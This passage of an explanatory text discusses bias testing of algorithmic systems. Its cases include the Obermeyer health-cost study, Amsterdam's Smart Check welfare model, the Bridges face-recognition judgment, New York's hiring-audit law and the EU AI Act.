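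*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. The software was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the following year, so the software was fair by that measure. But the Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

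The full study, which Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treated Black patients. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate their needs.

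Comparing how many people the software selected from each group would not have exposed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those with scores high enough for automatic selection, so they seemed well represented. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose to 46.5%.

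To test whether the choice of label was responsible, the researchers trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The two models captured many of the same costs and illnesses, so a developer comparing their overall accuracy would have had little sign that the choice mattered so much.

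Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Haste does not obviously explain the use of cost as a measure. A hurried team would probably have used cost data because they were easy to get from insurance claims, but non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies also built tools that predicted costs. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. More time would have helped only if someone had asked whether cost meant the same thing for every group.

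The researchers showed their results to the developer, which confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together, they changed the label to one that combined health and cost, keeping the rest of the model's design. At the same scores, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Wrong labels distort some measures more than others. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that decision rules requiring equal selection rates were more robust to wrong labels than some rules based on error rates. But that robustness is of limited use if equal selection is the wrong goal, as it would be for a programme meant for the sickest patients.

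### When a raw gap is enough to stop a release

A developer could use these cautions to avoid ever acting on a gap, since another unmeasured difference might always explain it. The product can keep making errors while researchers argue. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a repair, but the errors harm people whatever the cause. In the dictation example, group B's nurses still get serious mistakes in 14% of their recordings after the team traces the gap to noise.

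The conflict between fairness measures is also a weaker excuse for some systems than for others. It applies most strongly to events that nobody can predict perfectly, such as illness or reoffending. In speech and face recognition, people can usually establish the right answer, and developers can sometimes bring errors close to zero for everyone. The companies named in *Gender Shades* reduced both their errors on darker-skinned women and their overall error rates, so the original gaps were not an unavoidable result of differences between faces.

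A raw gap should therefore be enough to stop a release when the answers used for scoring are reliable for every group, the worst-group error is above a limit set in advance, and sampling error cannot explain the excess. The limit should depend on how much harm an error does and whether people can notice and correct it. If the hospital had set a limit of 10% for serious dictation mistakes and one group's rate was firmly established at 14%, it could justify keeping its existing system until the developer fixed the software, without first knowing whether noise, accents or poor training data caused the mistakes.

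Delaying software that performs poorly for a group does not protect that group if the existing system is even worse. For example, if the software misses 14% of the group's cases and doctors miss 30%, a delay leaves patients with the higher miss rate. The comparison has to use the same group and the same kind of error.

For risk scores, a difference in error rates between groups should be treated as a reason to investigate before release. The developer would check calibration in each group, look for people missing from the data, and compare the recorded outcome with a more direct measure of what the score is meant to predict. The developer should have to produce this evidence because it usually has the data and can delay the launch. If the difference remains unexplained, the possibility of a harmless explanation should not be enough to justify release.

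*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate at which a newer chest X-ray model wrongly declared sick patients healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. These groups almost certainly differ in how often their X-rays show disease, so the gap alone can't show how much a better model would reduce it. A hospital could have radiologists read the same images and compare their missed cases with the model's in each age group. If the model missed more cases than the radiologists did in either group, the hospital would have a reason not to rely on it for that group, even without an explanation for the difference.

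Equal results between groups need checking too, and the most useful check may require no computing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether what a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers who predicted health costs could have asked this before training, when the label would have been easiest to change.

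## Designing and testing with the people affected

Developers who used health costs to measure patients' needs might have noticed the mistake sooner if they had talked to patients. Someone who can't get to appointments knows that her low medical bills don't mean she is healthy. A benchmark covers only what its makers thought to test, so developers need other ways to find out what they missed.

### The design cycle

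User-centred design means building and testing a system around the needs of the people who will use it or be affected by it, from the start. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the process in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard that ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It has four activities:

1. Learn the context of use: who will use the system, for what, and in what surroundings.
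2. Set requirements based on what those people need.
3. Produce a design, often beginning with sketches or a rough prototype.
4. Test the design against the requirements, then return to whichever activity needs more work.

A team building dictation software for a hospital would start by watching nurses dictate notes on a ward. If it learned that they rarely have time to reread a transcript, it might require the software to ask them to confirm every drug name. When nurses tried a prototype, they might find the constant questions so annoying that they confirmed everything without looking. The team would then change the design and test it again. ISO expects several rounds of design and testing, because people often can't explain what they need until they see a possible solution.

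ISO claims that this approach makes a project more likely to finish on time and within budget. If so, a deadline is a poor reason to skip it. But some of the savings, such as those from fewer help desk calls, come later, so a product manager with three months to launch may not benefit from them.

### When the people affected are not the users

In a police face search, the officer is the user, and the person who may be wrongly arrested never touches the software. Similarly, a welfare caseworker uses a risk score that can lead to an investigation of the applicant. ISO tells designers to identify everyone a system could affect, directly or indirectly, and prefers the term "human-centred" for this reason. But its principle of involving people throughout the project applies only to users, whom it defines as people who interact with the system. A police force could follow that principle by consulting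 only officers, who have an interest in getting more leads.

Madaio and colleagues used a broader category in their workshops, "direct stakeholders", which included anyone directly affected by somebody else's use of a system, whether by choice or not. A customer who pays for the system may not be a direct stakeholder.

### Four ways to involve people

The table gives rough estimates for a system of moderate size.

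| Method | Who needs paying | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and co-design before building | Affected people, and specialists such as doctors | 1 to 3 months |
| Trials on the real task | Participants, and staff who check the results | 1 to 6 months |
| Audits led by users | The users, and staff who sort their findings | Days to weeks, once there is something to try |
| Reporting channels after release | Staff who investigate reports | As long as the system is in use |

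Interviews can reveal that a team has chosen the wrong task. In co-design, participants also help to shape the system. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), about AI that records emergency care for children, cites a project in which doctors, nurses and paramedics helped to design a system that explains its advice. How it presented the explanations mattered as much as the algorithm. In another project, clinicians showed that current explanation methods were poorly suited to people short of time. An accuracy benchmark would not have measured how well explanations were presented or whether they suited busy clinicians.

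A trial shows what people do with a system's output. Bean and colleagues ran one and found that chatbots with good medical knowledge did little for the people consulting them. When the people affected are not the users, the trial has to follow them too, for example by checking whether the welfare applicants a system flagged had made mistakes.

In a user-led audit, the users decide what to examine. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how Twitter users found racial bias in how the site cropped pictures, and how small business owners investigated whether Yelp treated companies worse if they didn't advertise with it. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that users often quickly notice serious problems that formal audits have missed. One reason is that some harms appear only in particular situations, which experts may not anticipate, as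 *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out. Crowdsourced workers are a weaker substitute because they may not resemble the system's users and they perform set tasks outside their normal lives.

Users can audit only what they can see. Anyone on Twitter could upload a picture and look at the result, but a person in a police database can't run a search to see whose face matches theirs. Users also look for failures instead of sampling at random, so their findings don't show how common a problem is. *WeAudit* (2025) reports that companies have struggled to turn these findings into repairs and describes a tool intended to help. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that lets a community collect its members' real conversations with language models, along with what each person wanted and whether they thought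 the answer worked. The community can then compare results between its own groups.

A reporting channel can catch problems that appear only after months of use or when people start using a system in a new way. But it helps only those who know the system has affected them, and a rejected job applicant may not know this.

### Late and indirect involvement

Deng and colleagues found little evidence that companies involved users in checking AI systems before 2022. Studies since 2023 describe companies asking users to test systems and look for harmful behaviour, and passing users' complaints to auditors. Most of this involvement is indirect, because staff such as user researchers relay users' comments to the development team. It also tends to come after the team has settled the core features, when users can still report that a detector misses their faces but have little chance of persuading the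 team to build something else.

Deadlines are one reason teams don't involve the people affected. In two studies, attempts to have outside specialists evaluate a model failed because the budget was too small and the specialists weren't available when the team needed them. But more time alone would not remove the other obstacles. Companies also had trouble recruiting people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data, and managers were reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders.

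Scale also makes it harder to involve the people affected. *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that the desire to scale may conflict with community-centred solutions. A company that wanted to interview people from twelve groups in each of forty countries would have to recruit 480 sets of participants. It could do this gradually if it entered a few countries at a time, but not if it launched in all forty at once.

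A company that consults people only about performance gaps may also miss what else they care about. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness above performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. The company could close every gap in its error rates and still face objections to collecting the data.

### Whether earlier involvement changes outcomes

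Few AI projects involve affected people early, so there is little evidence for comparing early involvement with the usual approach. *Who Is in the Room?* cites a review of AI in healthcare that screened 819 articles and found only nine with meaningful use of value-sensitive design, a method for building people's values into technology. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that most participatory projects consult people during a single phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem and deploying the system.

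*The Right to AI* (2025) lists nine participatory projects and their outcomes. In a test on historical data, one project's algorithm made more equitable decisions than people had. Another project, in which patients and clinicians helped design a medical system, reportedly reduced diagnostic bias and increased trust.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that participation caused the improvement. An algorithm designed without participants might also have been more equitable than the human decisions. A fair comparison would need a rare kind of experiment, in which two teams with the same budget and data each build a version of the system. One team would meet affected people before choosing what to predict, and the other would meet them only before release.

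There is better evidence that participants can change a design. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam did so, although the system they changed still failed.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city had good reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

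Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for flagging potentially incorrect welfare applications, and published a joint investigation in 2025. MIT Technology Review's account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Caseworkers were already screening applications and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find a larger share of incorrect applications, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

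The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. Investigators' judgements about which cases deserved investigation were partly subjective, and over half of the training cases were labelled as deserving it, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

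The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. In late 2021 the city presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor, and to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

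In May 2022 they tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
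| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable, but it was also a judgement about which harm mattered most, and applicants were well placed to help make it.

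The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had labelled as deserving investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities, and they did the reverse among the other applicants. The gap by nationality almost disappeared in tests, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

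Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. The city went ahead and told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, promised fewer unnecessary investigations and more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics.

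The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations rose, and the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

The city's own account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Both accounts support the conclusion that the city could not show the model was free of discrimination.

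In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Would more time have been enough?

Amsterdam had no competitor to beat, spent about four years on the project, and tested for bias at several stages, so haste is a poor explanation for this failure. The team trained the model on unreliable labels and then used it on applicants who differed from those in the training data. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the score needed to trigger an investigation was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. That may have been easy to fix, but raising the threshold would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

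Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. As a rough illustration, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in almost one in five pilots of a model that wrongly flagged both at the same rate. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 7,000 applications, or one to two years at the pilot's pace. More time could have settled whether the bias was real, but meanwhile the city would have kept investigating innocent people flagged by a model it didn't trust.

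Amsterdam's care still protected people. The city checked the May 2022 model by nationality and found the gap before the model affected anyone, and it later stopped after one pilot. A hurried team might have skipped the nationality check and put the model straight into use.

The case is a poor test of early participation because the Participation Council first saw the plan about two years into the work and had no power to stop it. If the city had asked in 2019 whether to build such a system, the council would probably have given the same answer, at a much lower cost.

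### Participation after the decision

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls it "participation-washing" when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. Critics complain that an organisation can ask people about details after deciding to build the system, then cite the consultation as evidence of support. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes an older version of the problem from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies adopted participatory design to improve office technology and cut costs. Customers got better products, but the people who helped with the design did not necessarily benefit and seldom gained any power.

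Smart Check gives the critics a good example. The Participation Council told the city to stop, and the city carried on for another 20 months. Openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm. In January 2024 the city abolished the council. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients until it had a replacement for the council.

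Defenders of the consultation can point out that it removed variables the members considered discriminatory and put their objections on record. The city council's concerns later reflected those objections. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because members feared another scandal. A democratic argument against giving such a body a veto is that elected politicians answer to all residents, including those who pay for benefits.

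That argument is weaker in this case because the elected council learned of the project so late. Consultation can be genuine without a veto, but somebody with the power to stop the project should hear the objections before most of the money has been spent, and should have to answer them in public. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* also urges organisations to treat participation in design as work and to build long-term relationships with participants. In the most demanding form of participation, according to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), communities help decide whether a model should be built at all.

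### Deciding not to build

*Which Humans?* recommends starting with the problem and considering solutions that may not involve AI. Van der Vliet and other advocates said welfare recipients faced living costs that rose faster than benefits, constant paperwork, and officials who distrusted them, none of which a better fraud score would have solved.

De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Its errors would probably do less harm, since a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts proposes another alternative, concentrating on preventing fraud. She finds it hard to say whether governments should give up fraud-detection algorithms entirely.

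Abandoning a model leaves the existing system in place. In Amsterdam, that meant returning to caseworkers who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, complained that the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact. Van der Vliet answered that the Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

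Her position is consistent, because the city could have tested its caseworkers for bias and tried to correct any bias it found without building a model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

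## Rules that require testing by group, and how they have worked

Amsterdam chose to check its model for bias, but an organisation that tests voluntarily can also stop testing or withhold the results. A law can remove that choice, and Britain, New York City and the European Union have each tried this in a different way.

### How a duty changes the incentive

In the earlier model of two competing companies, if missed failures cost a company nothing, it earned more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival did. It earned 130 by skipping and 100 by testing if the rival tested, and 90 by skipping and 70 by testing if the rival didn't.

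Suppose a law fines any company that launches without testing 35, and the regulator catches every offender. A company that skips testing then earns 95 if its rival tests and 55 if its rival also skips, so both companies test and earn 100 each. That is more than the 90 each would earn without the law, because neither loses business to a rival that skips testing. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the expected fine falls to 17.5, and skipping is again more profitable than testing.

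A duty can't supply missing data or expertise, though it gives a company a reason to pay for both.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Under the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on how this duty applies to live face recognition. Edward Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over its use of NEC's software on a Cardiff street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018.

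The force had made one equality assessment in April 2017, which raised no concerns. It had never tried to find out, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. A lower court had excused this because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The appeal judges disagreed, since the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information.

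One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the software's alerts, 66% of those for men and 82% of those for women were false, though a number of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% were for people the officer classed as white north European, which leaves about three for everyone else. Everyone else would have had a higher rate of false alerts than white people if they made up 1% of the people who walked past the cameras, but a much lower rate if they made up 10%. The officer couldn't tell which group had the higher rate, because the system deleted the data of people who set off no alert.

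A manager on NEC's side said the training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide mix of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to show the software was unbiased. The judges accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but held that the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it to a supplier or use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse.

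Much of this argument was about training data, but a buyer can test software without that data, as the National Physical Laboratory's later test of NEC's product showed. Measured error rates are also better evidence, because balanced training data don't guarantee balanced results.

According to the judgment, a public body must consider equality before it adopts a policy and keep doing so afterwards, "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". If it lacks the relevant information, it must get it, which often means consulting the groups concerned. It only has to take reasonable steps. The duty still applies if the project is called a trial. It also applies if officers check each match, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

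The duty requires a public body to properly consider how its decision would affect each group, but the body can choose how much weight to give those effects. In 2024, police chiefs had the error rates for their face search software by ethnicity and sex, and lowered the threshold anyway. A separate part of the Equality Act forbids discrimination, but Bridges had not sued under it. The court granted only a declaration that the force had broken the law.

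The judgment may still have led to more testing. The judges hoped that every force planning to use the technology would check it for racial and gender bias, and the London and South Wales forces had NEC's software tested in 2023. The two forces might have done this without the case, but it gave them a strong reason to.

### New York's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers private companies as well. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have had an independent auditor test the tool within the past year. It must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

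$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group selected}}{\text{share of the most selected group selected}}$$

The city's rules include a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. These are some of the intersectional groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
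| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, the usual warning level. They make up 0.7% of the data, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2%. The rule has a statistical reason, since selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But it also lets auditors leave out the group with the lowest ratio, when the city could have required employers to collect more data on small groups over several years.

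The ratio also can't show whether the tool wrongly rejects suitable people from one group more often than from another, because it compares only how often each group succeeds. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, two groups could have equal shares above the median but very unequal chances of an interview. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, which can hide low ratios for particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics.

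The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### Who decides whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, much as a job seeker would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

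These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same software and count its score for 40% of the decision. If the first gives experience and a written test 30% each, the law applies because the software's score counts the most. If the second gives a manager's opinion 45%, the law doesn't apply, even though the score still counts for 40%. Outsiders can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

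Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers had also omitted a fifth of the ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

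An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to hide it, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. If hiding the audit saves an expected $50,000 in legal costs, hiding it pays unless the chance of being fined that full amount is above about 9%.

Companies that broke New York City's AI hiring law seem to have had little chance of being caught. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. The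 department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive overall under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. Better enforcement would help with employers the law clearly covers, but an inspector who finds no audit would still have to establish how much weight the employer gave the software. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it. They also suggest a central collection of audits and a minimum ratio.

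### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of the duty on developers, who must meet it before selling a system. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and policing, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because millions of people ask it for medical advice.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and statistically suitable for the groups the system is meant to be used on. The developer must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or basic rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state that level.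 The technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups.

This is much closer to a disaggregated evaluation than New York's ratios are. But the act sets no limit on the performance gap between groups or on the error rate for the worst-performing group. The meaning of "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" depends largely on technical standards, which are late.

Developers have often blamed privacy law for their lack of group labels. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data, which include race, health, religion and sexual orientation but not age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, added an article that lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, are not adequate. They must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them after correcting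 the bias. The article also permits this use by organisations that use high-risk systems and by developers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't require these additional groups to look for bias.

Keeping the data from other parties protects people, but it may make it harder for companies to share one test set, which would spare small groups repeated requests for data.

The same regulation postponed the main duties:

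| Provision | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, welfare and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

In December 2026, a company in the EU is allowed to use sensitive data to test a hiring system for bias, but the act won't require the test for another year. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that had not set up the necessary authorities. Starting on time would have meant enforcing requirements that nobody had yet defined precisely.

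Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Once a developer has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling identical ones. The exemption gives developers a reason to release untested systems before December 2027, so the law could temporarily add to the pressure for speed. Software that changes every few weeks may soon lose the exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

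### The federal retreat in the United States

In American law, a hiring practice can be illegal if it excludes one group more than others without a good business reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it is the main legal reason for an employer to care about its impact ratios. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination.

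People can still sue despite the order and the memo, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and neither document repeals it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a current case, tests whether suppliers of hiring software can face discrimination claims as well as employers. If they can, suppliers will have a stronger reason to test, since one faulty model could lead to claims from people who applied for jobs at hundreds of employers.

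The retreat has made a low ratio published under New York's law less likely to bring a federal investigation, so employers have less reason to hide the ratio but also less reason to fix the disparity behind it.

States have partly filled the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Under California rules from October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The California rules give employers a reason to test carefully but don't prescribe a method. California has since increased its scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

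Other measures have little to do with performance gaps. Mills describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. A California bill awaiting the governor's signature in September would have banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) concludes that despite the many bills, states and cities have passed few laws, and those are narrow.

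### Cost, empty tests and delay

Testing costs fall hardest on small firms because a good test is the same size whatever the size of the company. The hospital dictation test described earlier needs 5,200 speakers whether the supplier has ten customers or ten thousand. The EU has responded by letting small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, though they must still meet the requirements on data and accuracy. Exempting them from testing would be a mistake, since a small supplier can screen applicants for hundreds of employers. It would make more sense to scale the testing requirement to the number of people affected and the harm an error can do, and to pay for shared test sets.

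New York's required test is cheap by comparison, partly because it measures so little. It needs hardly more than counts of who applied and who got through. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company built to automate the test.

The best-supported complaint is that companies will test only as a formality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also exclude some of its past data if it discloses the choice. These faults are specific to this law, and legislators could correct them by specifying the measure, the minimum sample and the limit. But if the formula is fixed, companies may tune their tools to it and ignore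 everything else.

Some evidence suggests that rules delay or discourage the use of AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers pulling back too. Nobody knows whether this helped or hurt applicants, because the law doesn't require employers to measure bias in the human decisions that replace the tools.

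A rule that requires tests only for new systems can also keep a worse old one in use, such as the British police's previous face search software. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market has this flaw. Legislators could avoid it by requiring the same tests for old and new systems.

### Buyers' requirements and release gates

A large buyer can demand tests without waiting for a new law. British police have had four companies' face recognition products tested on the same photographs, and a supplier that refuses such a test risks losing the contract. This works only if the buyer cares about the people affected. Rite Aid apparently did not until a regulator stepped in.

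Under the *Bridges* judgment, a police force has a legal duty to satisfy itself about bias, so it needs to buy software it can test. New York also puts the duty on the buyer, but with less success. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually don't have direct access to the training data or the inner workings. The city has no power over suppliers based elsewhere, which is a good reason for a government with wider jurisdiction to regulate them.

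A release gate is a company's own rule that a product can't launch until it passes certain checks. It can work faster than a regulator or a buyer because the company has the system before anyone else and can test every version. Under a law that requires one audit a year, four of GPT-4o's five updates in its first year could have gone out between audits.

The managers who set a release gate can also waive it, which weakens it. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the scientist whose findings could not delay a launch worked at a company that had release procedures. Similarly, OpenAI still decides when to keep its promise to block a launch over a model's behaviour.

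A law could make release criteria harder to waive without prescribing every test. It could require a company to set limits on the error rate for the worst-served group before testing, keep the results for each group, and record who approved any release that exceeded the limits. A court or regulator could then see whether the company had known about a gap between groups, which outsiders have rarely been able to establish.
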